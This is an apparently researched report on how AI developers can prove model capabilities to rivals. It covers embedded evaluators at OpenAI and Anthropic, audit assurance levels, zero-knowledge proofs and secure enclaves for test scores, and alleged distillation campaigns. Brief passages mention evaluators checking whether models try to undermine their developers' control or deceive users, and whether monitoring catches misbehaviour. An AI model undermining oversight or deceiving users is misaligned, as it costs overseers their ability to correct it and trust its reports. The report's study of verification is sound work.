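OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four evaluators. OpenAI can ask all of them to redact confidential information or delay publication. The other terms vary between evaluators, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

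| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests work. Six weeks, with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses | One report, with no results about internal-only models |
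| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring systems | Subject to OpenAI's general terms |
| Goodfire | Problems that show up in a model's internals during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

These arrangements would do little to prove that an unreleased model is capable. They mostly concern safety, and Transluce cannot publish anything it learns about a model that OpenAI has not released. Transluce sends its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the board may receive assurance that rivals and the public do not.

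Critics objected that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, but it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should help readers judge how much the limits mattered.

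Evaluators also have to prevent leaks of what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

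### How much the evaluator takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits, which indicate how strong an auditor's grounds for a conclusion are. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 leave progressively less room for deception. They recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers (those no more than a year behind the best) and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders.

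The assurance levels were designed for claims about safety and security. A claim that a model can do a task usually needs less assurance, because an evaluator that brings its own tasks and watches the model complete them has seen the main evidence. A claim about what happens elsewhere in the company needs a higher level. To confirm that nobody helped the model with a past result, for example, an auditor would need trustworthy records of the whole project. To confirm that the company has no stronger model, the auditor would have to rule out a hidden one, which only level 4 is meant to do.

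Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. AISI's first result for "The Last Ones" would have expired as soon as Anthropic gave partners a newer version of the model.

### Reading an evaluator's report

Five points determine how far a report supports a capability claim. The table applies them to AISI's first report on Mythos Preview and METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic.

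| What to check | AISI on Mythos Preview | METR on Anthropic's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: who paid, chose the evaluator and set the tasks? | A government body, using its own tasks | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models. The main measure was Anthropic's own index |
| Model version: is it the one in the claim? | An early version, which a newer one outscored | Many models, since the claim is about a trend |
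| Depth of access: what did the evaluator see or do itself? | It ran the model | Eleven weeks on site, with interviews and internal data |
| Elicitation: how hard did the evaluator try? | Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, with scores still rising | Mostly an analysis of existing scores |
| Freedom to publish: who could remove or delay findings? | The report describes no terms | Anthropic could remove anything non-public, and METR could say that it had |

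Weaknesses in an evaluation matter more for some claims than for others. Poor elicitation would not undermine AISI's finding that Mythos Preview can complete a 32-step attack, but it would badly undermine a finding that the model could not. Limits on publishing do the most damage when the developer can remove unfavourable conclusions. If the developer can remove only the supporting evidence, and the evaluator can point out each gap, readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

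Deeper access doesn't always provide better evidence of capability. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who see only the finished model can miss dangers that arise while the company is training the model or using it internally. But a week of well-designed tests on the finished model may be better evidence of what it can do than months of interviews.

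### Whether dependent evaluators can be believed

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of the people involved.

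Donors fund METR, so it doesn't depend on developers for money. In August 2026 it reported receiving commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. But it can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and a developer that dislikes its findings can withdraw access.

So far METR has criticised Anthropic without suffering that penalty. In May, METR (2026) judged that a risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This record is somewhat reassuring, but a finding that would cost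 a developer billions of dollars in delayed sales would strain the relationship far more.

A rival can discount an evaluator's report for possible bias instead of ignoring it. Suppose the rival thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an unbiased evaluator would confirm 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A confirmation from an evaluator known to be unbiased would raise the rival's estimate to 90%. If there is a 30% chance that the evaluator would confirm whatever the developer wanted, a confirmation raises the estimate only to 72%. Confirmation by a second evaluator with the same 30% risk would raise it to 86% if the two evaluators' biases are unrelated, but only to 74% if shared ties to the developer mean that either both are biased or neither is. A single unfavourable report would lower the estimate from 50% to 10% however large the risk of bias, because a biased evaluator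 would never write one.

Whether a finding is unfavourable depends on the reader. METR's suggestion that Anthropic's speed-up was closer to a factor of two than Anthropic's wording implied is awkward for a company that has to reassure a regulator, but flattering to one that wants to impress investors. Evaluators who worry about dangerous AI may also be quicker to believe that a model is powerful than that its developer is exaggerating. Rivals should therefore give a safety evaluator's criticism less weight when the evaluator claims that a model is stronger than its developer admits.

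Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a new body would oversee the auditors, as one oversees the accountants of American listed companies. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Government funding would not reassure a foreign state that suspects the evaluator of serving its own government. That state could write the test questions itself. It would then have to trust the evaluator only to run the right model and report the answers honestly.

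## Proving a score without revealing the weights

With cryptography, a rival doesn't need to trust an evaluator to run the right model. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. Here the computation is the whole test, and the secret inputs are the model's weights. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that signs a statement of what it ran, can support the same claim with far less computation, but only for people who trust the chip.

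### From secret weights to a proven score

Suppose a developer wants to prove that its secret model answered 420 of 500 multiple-choice questions correctly. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, call this "verifiable testing". It takes six steps:

1. The developer makes a hash commitment to the weights, with a secret random number mixed in, and publishes the resulting fingerprint.
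2. It rewrites the model as arithmetic constraints, which are equations that use only addition and multiplication. A tiny model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ becomes three constraints: *a* = *w*₁*x*₁, *b* = *w*₂*x*₂ and *y* = *a* + *b*. A language model needs billions.
3. It runs the test in the ordinary way and records every intermediate value, such as *a* and *b*.
4. For each question, it proves that it has weights that match the fingerprint, and intermediate values that satisfy every constraint and lead from the question to the answer.
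5. It proves the total with further constraints that compare each answer with the answer key and count the matches. It can then publish the count and keep the answers secret.
6. Anyone can check the proof with a public program. The program needs the fingerprint, the questions, the answer key and the score, but not the weights.

The proof can be much shorter than the computation because of a property of polynomials. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, explain that many systems encode the whole record of a computation as a polynomial and check it at a few points. A false step produces a different polynomial from the one the constraints require, and two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a million and there are 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, a false record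 passes a check at one random point with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. The developer must commit to the polynomial before learning the point. In practice, the developer calculates the point by hashing the commitment, so nobody else has to choose it.

### The three guarantees

Let *x* stand for everything public (the fingerprint, questions, answer key and score) and *w* for everything secret (the weights and intermediate values). The constraints form a circuit *C*, and *C*(*x*, *w*) = 0 means they all hold. The developer runs Prove(*x*, *w*) to get a proof *π*, and the checker runs Verify(*x*, *π*), which returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject".

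Completeness means that an honest developer can always prove a true claim. If *C*(*x*, *w*) = 0, then Verify(*x*, Prove(*x*, *w*)) = 1.

Soundness means that a false claim almost never passes. If no *w* satisfies *C*(*x*, *w*) = 0, then for any cheating program *P*\* with realistic computing power, Pr[Verify(*x*, *P*\*(*x*)) = 1] ≤ *ε*, where *ε* is tiny. A proof of a score needs a stronger property, knowledge soundness, which requires the developer to have *w*. The fingerprint is far shorter than the weights, so many sets of weights share it, and some of them might well get every question right. Nobody could find those weights, so their existence would prove nothing about the developer.

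Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about *w* except that the claim is true. More precisely, there is a program Sim that never sees *w* but produces proofs that no practical test can distinguish from real ones, written Sim(*x*) ≈ Prove(*x*, *w*). Anything a rival could learn from a real proof, it could also learn from a simulated one, which contains no information about the weights. A cheater can't use Sim to forge proofs, because Sim works only if it can set the random checks in advance.

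### Why rounding and non-linear steps are expensive

Models normally compute with rounded numbers, so the result depends on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Chips change the order depending on how many requests they are handling. A proof needs one correct result for every step, so the developer first has to build an integer version of the model in which all rounding follows fixed rules.

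Each rounding step then needs its own constraints. Suppose the rule is to divide by 16 and drop the remainder. For 50, the developer supplies the quotient 3 and the remainder 2, and a constraint checks that 50 = 16 × 3 + 2. A dishonest developer can pass this check with other values, because proof systems do their arithmetic modulo a prime number. Modulo 97, a quotient of 10 and a remainder of 84 would pass, since 16 × 10 + 84 = 244, and 244 minus two 97s is 50. Even if the remainder must be between 0 and 15, a quotient of 88 with a remainder of 0 would pass, so the quotient needs a limit too. If the numbers being rounded are always below 64, the quotient is at most 3. The developer can then write the remainder as four binary digits, which takes five more constraints, and the quotient as two, which takes another three. The total is nine constraints for an operation that takes a chip almost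 no work.

Newer systems check such limits by looking values up in a table. They also need tables for non-linear functions such as exponentials, which additions and multiplications can't compute exactly. Language models compute many exponentials in a step called softmax, which determines how much attention each token gives to every earlier one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 700 billion lookups for one text of 16,384 tokens in a model with 32 billion parameters.

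Most of a model's computation is multiplying large matrices, which takes comparatively little computation to prove. To check that *AB* = *C*, someone can pick a random list of numbers *r* and check that *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. Exponentials have no comparable shortcut. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), softmax, which uses exponentials, took 56% to 64% of the proving time for models with a little over a billion parameters, even though the texts were only 512 tokens long.

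The integer version is also a slightly different model. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Test scores differ less than this figure suggests. Solberg's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. When a developer claims that its model is capable, using the integer version may lower the score by a point or two, but it doesn't weaken the proof, because the developer has that version too.

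### From nanoGPT to 400 billion parameters

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presented the first end-to-end demonstration of proving test results for any kind of model. The largest language model tested was a nanoGPT with only 250,000 parameters. Each token needed its own proof, which took 46 minutes to generate and required a 219-gigabyte file of precomputed values, though anyone could check it in under three seconds. At that speed, a test of 500 questions with one-token answers would have taken 16 days.

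They suggested handling the delay with an approach they called "predict, then prove". The developer runs the model at normal speed, saves the inputs and outputs, and produces the proofs later. It can therefore announce a score on launch day and publish the proof the following week. Since all the tokens are known by then, many machines can work on different proofs at the same time.

Their system also required a set-up procedure that generates secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Many people contribute to the procedure, and it is safe if at least one of them destroys their share, so a suspicious rival would want to contribute. The two newest systems in the table below, FlashProve and Sable, rely on hash functions and need no such secret.

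| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 0.25 million parameters | 46 minutes per token | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 6.5 minutes per run | 0.2 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |
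| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |

The figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system, come from a later measurement in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper also proposes a much faster method, but the method's proofs include some of the model's weights.

FlashProve is the most relevant system for a developer with a secret model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced it on 2 November. Anthropic tested it on Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so the prover has to work only on those. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the one earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. Razzaq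 (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that a batch of 24 requests takes a little under four minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes but is done only once per model. Proving still uses 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

Anthropic and its academic partners proved the three guarantees for FlashProve's protocol in Lean. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that the paper, the Lean version and the working code might not match, so a person still has to compare them. The program that writes the proofs has no formal verification. A bug in it could leak the weights but couldn't make a false claim pass, because whether a claim passes depends on the program that checks the proofs. The developer therefore bears most of the risk from the proof-writing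 program.

### The price of a 500-question test

Sable gives the best basis for an estimate because each of its proofs covers a complete answer, including how the model chose each token and when it stopped. If each question and its answer total up to 4,096 tokens, 500 proofs would take about 13 hours on one graphics chip (500 × 92.5 seconds). Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents per proof, which comes to $32 for the test. The proofs would fill 71 gigabytes, and checking them would take 2.6 hours on a single processor core. If the model reasoned at length and used 16,384 tokens per question, the test would take 55 hours and cost about $140.

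But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them, the number from only 40 tests of this size, would leak a closed model's weights. A developer could use Sable to prove an open-weight model's score to people who lack the hardware to rerun the test, but shouldn't use it for a closed model.

FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next one, which is enough for a multiple-choice test. Proving the answers to 500 questions in batches of 24 takes 1.3 hours on one H100 and produces 9.4 gigabytes of proofs. For 500 written answers of 500 tokens each, the same method would need 250,000 proofs and take 27 days. Another setting checks every token of a stored reply at once, but its standard is looser than requiring each token to be the model's most likely one.

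Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than length. Leading developers rarely disclose the size of their models, but even one with ten times as many active parameters as Maverick should need only about 13 hours of chip time for the multiple-choice test. FlashProve, however, handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports a limit of about 16,000 for a system from the start-up Attestable. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. At FlashProve's top speed, proving that many tokens would take one H100 ten and a half days, and it would actually take longer because the computation for attention grows with the square of the length.

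Some proof systems save time by proving only a random sample of the model's layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) did this with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but it does not claim to hide the weights and warns that a small sample does not authenticate the whole computation.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A developer could train its model on the 500 questions, commit to the weights and produce a flawless proof of a perfect score. South and colleagues acknowledge this. The remedy is to choose the questions after the developer has committed to the weights, since it can no longer train the model on them. A rival could even write them:

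1. The developer publishes a single commitment that covers the weights, the prompt and the rule for choosing each token.
2. The rival publishes new questions, a random seed for the model's word choices, and a commitment to the answer key.
3. The developer runs the model and submits its answers by a deadline. Missing answers count as wrong.
4. The rival reveals the answer key, and the developer proves that the committed model produced the answers. Any answer it can't prove also counts as wrong.

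Each part of this closes a loophole. If the developer could commit to 50 models, it could pick the best one after seeing the questions. If it could choose the seed after seeing the answer key, a model with a 40% chance of getting each question right could reach 99% with ten tries per question. The prompt matters most, because a developer that could write a secret prompt after reading the questions could have an expert put the answers in it, and the proof would still be valid.

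Drawing questions at random from an existing secret collection is less safe than writing new ones, because the developer may already have some of them. Suppose the developer has obtained 1,000 of the 10,000 questions in a collection, and its model would otherwise score 60%. In a test of 500 questions drawn from the collection, the model would have seen about 50. If it answered all of those correctly, its score would rise to about 64%.

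With the prompt fixed in advance, the proof also rules out human help on ordinary questions. It can't when the model uses tools, because a tool's output enters the computation as an input, and a "search engine" could be a person typing answers. South and colleagues also point out that if a test scores code by running it, a developer that wants to keep the code secret must also prove that it ran the code correctly, which is much harder.

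A proven test score does not show which model customers get. To show that, the developer has to prove the replies it sends customers against the same commitment, and it would probably prove only a random sample because proofs take so much computation. The integer version makes this difficult, because FlashProve's integer model picks a different token from the ordinary one at roughly 7% to 9% of positions. Even at 7%, a 50-token reply from the ordinary model would match the integer model throughout only about 3% of the time, so an honest developer usually couldn't prove it by the strict standard.

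*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, proposes checking random pieces of the computation that the server actually ran, allowing for rounding. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song has tested the fastest version on a complete proof only for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and has not yet shown that this version is zero-knowledge.

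The constraints are public, and in South and colleagues' system they also reveal the general type of model. Proof sizes and proving times can hint at its size. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps the proof for each component at about 3.5 kilobytes whatever the model's width, but anyone who can count the proofs could still work out the number of layers. Song aims to hide both the number of layers and the width, but the present design reveals the rough dimensions of some models. A developer could disguise a model's size by padding the computation with dummy work, but this would make the proofs even slower.

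### Secure enclaves

An enclave keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter them. The chipmaker builds a secret signing key into each chip and certifies the matching public key. To prove a score, the developer loads the weights and a public testing program into the enclave. The chip hashes both, runs the test and signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the hashes, the score and a number supplied by the checker. The number stops the developer from reusing an old attestation. The checker verifies the signature and confirms that the program's hash matches that of the published code.

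*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes such a procedure for safety benchmarks. Its enclave can hide the test questions from the developer and the weights from the organiser. That would have prevented the problem with FrontierMath, where the developer had most of the answers.

Enclaves add little overhead because the model runs almost normally. Peng and colleagues rate the overhead as low for enclaves and moderate to high for zero-knowledge proofs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reduces the overhead further by hashing the weights only once, at start-up, and by having the hardware attest once to a temporary key that then signs every reply. An enclave can also run the original model, so nobody has to build an integer version.

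The weakness is the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secret keys from enclaves made by the leading chipmakers. Some used only software, measuring side effects such as timing. Others put a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the traffic. Chipmakers generally say that their enclaves are not designed to withstand attacks by someone with physical access. That exception is serious for capability claims because the developer usually owns the machine and has a motive to cheat. With a stolen signing key, it could sign any score it liked. Putting the machine in somebody else's building would solve that problem, but the new host could attack the hardware to steal the weights.

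A rival state has a further reason to doubt an attestation. Song points out that it shifts trust to the chipmaker's root keys, the master keys it uses to vouch for every chip. Chinese officials reading a statement signed by an American chip would have to believe that the American government had not obtained those keys or ordered a false signature, and American officials would have the same doubt about a Chinese chip. Running the test on chips from both countries and requiring both signatures would help, because a forger would need to compromise both. But each state would have to let the other's chip handle its secret weights.

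The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, has designed a verification system for parties with little trust in each other. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the traffic in a data centre and rerunning random samples of the work on computers with no outside connection. MIRI keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case the technology matures.

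### What works at frontier scale

Of the two methods, only enclaves can handle a leading model on long tasks today. An attestation should satisfy most customers and investors, and a government that trusts the chipmaker. It is much less convincing to a rival company that suspects the developer of tampering with its own machines, and a hostile state would probably dismiss it.

Zero-knowledge proofs suit those harder audiences better, because the checker doesn't have to trust the developer, an evaluator or a chipmaker. For now they are practical only for short questions, and the largest demonstration used an open-weight model that was no longer among the best. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on verification, says real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. A score doesn't need real-time proofs, though. A developer that adapted FlashProve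 to its own model could let a rival write 500 multiple-choice questions and return a proven score within a day or so, if the model is no more than ten times Maverick's active size.

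## What proof gives away to rivals

Even a zero-knowledge proof, which hides every weight, tells a rival that the claimant's model earned the score. Any evidence good enough to convince a rival gives something away, and the loss can take four forms:

- Possibility: the rival learns that somebody's model can do the task.
- Lead: it learns how far ahead the claimant is.
- Method: it learns something about how the claimant built the model.
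- Means to copy: it gets material, such as the weights or a large stock of answers, that it can use to give its own model the same ability.

A claimant can suffer one of these losses without the others. For instance, a rival can copy an ability from a model's answers without learning how the developer produced it.

### A rumour about two prize problems

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It set its agents to work on all the open ones, and four days later they had the Navier–Stokes proof. According to Axios, Altman said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too."

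The rumour was exaggerated. OpenAI later connected it with Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had solved the forced Euler problem, which carries no prize. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof, so it had spent millions of dollars because of a claim that nobody had proved and that wasn't true as stated.

Claimants can give away the secret that something is possible just by talking about it, before they prove anything. Suppose solving a famous problem is worth $50 million to a rival and an attempt costs $5 million. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%. A rival that puts the chance at 5% won't try, but it will if a rumour raises its estimate to 15%. Proof might raise the estimate to 40%, but by then the rival is already trying.

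It's less clear how much the rumour contributed to OpenAI's success. Since 28 August the company had been training a new internal model with unprecedented results in mathematics, and it cites both the rumour and the model as reasons for the effort. OpenAI would probably have tried the model on some famous problems before long even without the rumour, and it might have failed if it had heard the rumour but had only an older model. The rumour probably explains why the effort began that Tuesday, and the new model probably explains most of why it succeeded, but we can't separate their effects from a single case.

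Buckmaster thinks the rumour revealed more than the fact that the problem could be solved. According to Scientific American, he alleged that word of the pair's method had reached OpenAI, though OpenAI also had agents trying to prove the opposite result. If he is right, the episode is weaker evidence of what a rival can do when it knows only that a problem is solvable.

### How quickly rivals catch up

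OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length and that scores rose with more training and more thinking time, but it kept the training details private. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks later, and Google released an experimental one in December. DeepSeek then released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1's preview. A newsletter from that month, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, found that R1 rivalled o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost.

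DeepSeek was probably already working on something similar, since ten weeks is a short time to start from nothing. But o1 showed every other developer that this line of research worked, which may have been more useful to them than any single technical detail.

More recently, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag grew to six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the leading model. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

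Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier depends on the task and the test. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months for hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate for those skills was six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them to public tests, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

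In April 2026, for example, Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones". By mid-August, according to the American standards agency NIST (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3 had also completed it, though in only one of ten attempts. The best closed models by then completed it in six or seven of ten.

All these figures measure how long rivals take to catch up by any means, including their own research, so they do not show how much rivals learned from the leaders' disclosures. They do suggest a rough limit on the value of secrecy. If rivals will match a released model within four to ten months anyway, hiding its method can preserve the lead for only that long. Secrecy may preserve a longer lead for unreleased models, which these comparisons leave out.

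Evidence about an unreleased model gives rivals information about the claimant's lead that they can't get from public rankings, as OpenAI acknowledged about its loss curve. A claimant can reveal less by proving that the model's score passed a threshold instead of proving the exact score. Proof that a model scored at least 400 out of 500 may be enough to convince a rival that it is strong, without revealing whether it scored 401 or 490.

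### Why developers hide the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and developers often show users only a summary. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding o1's raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the full text, to make distillation harder.

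A model's written reasoning is valuable to rivals because they can train their own models to imitate it, and a model in training learns from every token it has to predict. The answer to an AIME problem is a number of at most three digits, so a rival that collects only answers gets a few tokens of training material per problem. The reasoning might run to 10,000 tokens and show how to choose an approach, notice a mistake and start again.

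Hiding a model's reasoning weakens most capability claims only slightly. If a model keeps answering new questions correctly, a tester doesn't need to see its reasoning to conclude that it can answer such questions. The reasoning matters more to a tester who suspects that the model looked up the answers, or who wants to know whether it is trying to deceive its users.

### The distillation allegations

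American accusations that Chinese developers were training on the outputs of American models became prominent when DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said at the time that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers had already seen people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

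Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gave the first detailed figures in February 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* that Anthropic also accused Alibaba in June. In a September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers.

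| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure among the main cases |

Anthropic based its February accusations on internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It said some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

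The September report also alleges that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as its own model's. It allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If so, anyone who tested Moonshot's model through its API during that period may have been partly testing Claude.

In April a White House memo also accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Three weeks later OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

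The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, also quote the ministry as saying that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. This defends the practice but doesn't address whether the six companies did what the agencies described. None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

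Outsiders can't check the accusations, because the evidence is in the accusers' own records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that Chinese progress would look less like a failure of those limits if people knew how much of it came from American models. But its accusations are specific, and OpenAI, Google and the American government have made similar ones, so it seems likely that large-scale distillation took place.

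It is harder to say how much distillation helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much it contributed to China's AI industry as a whole. But the quantities were large enough to matter. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that about 800,000 examples produced with R1 could turn much smaller models into good reasoners, and the alleged Alibaba total is almost 190 times that. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the companies collected. ByteDance apparently also expected distillation to help, since Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026) reports that the company's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result.

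Distillation also leaves the copier dependent on the original developer, because it has to wait for each new model before it can copy it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

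### How much a test gives away

To prove a capability, a developer can let outsiders question its model without giving away enough answers to train on. Epoch AI's standard test on GPQA Diamond, for example, asks 198 questions 16 times each, producing 3,168 answers, or 0.4% of the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment. If the developer hides the reasoning, a rival can do very little with these answers. The serious loss comes from selling unlimited access to the public, which most developers do for the revenue.

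Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Outsiders have still tested Mythos Preview under restricted access.

Researchers have shown that someone with API access can sometimes recover small parts of a closed model, though nobody has publicly recovered a whole leading model this way. Developers can make such recovery harder by withholding word probabilities and limiting the number of queries.

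The table sets out the main losses from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Possibility | Lead | Method | Means to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Yes, if rivals believe it | Roughly, if it includes a score | No | No |
| Loss curve | Yes | Yes, including the pace of improvement | Which stage of training produces the gains | No |
| Published result, such as a proof | Yes | Partly, since it shows the model at its best | How the model solved that problem | Only for that result |
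| Unopened hash commitment | Only through the announcement that comes with it | No | No | No |
| Leaderboard entry | Yes | Yes, against every model listed | No | Very little |
| Public API | Yes | Yes, on any task a rival cares to test | Some details of design | Yes, through distillation |
| Published weights | Yes | Yes | The design, but not the training data or process | Yes, completely |
| Evaluator's report | Yes | As much as the report states | Only if the evaluator leaks it | Only if the evaluator leaks it |
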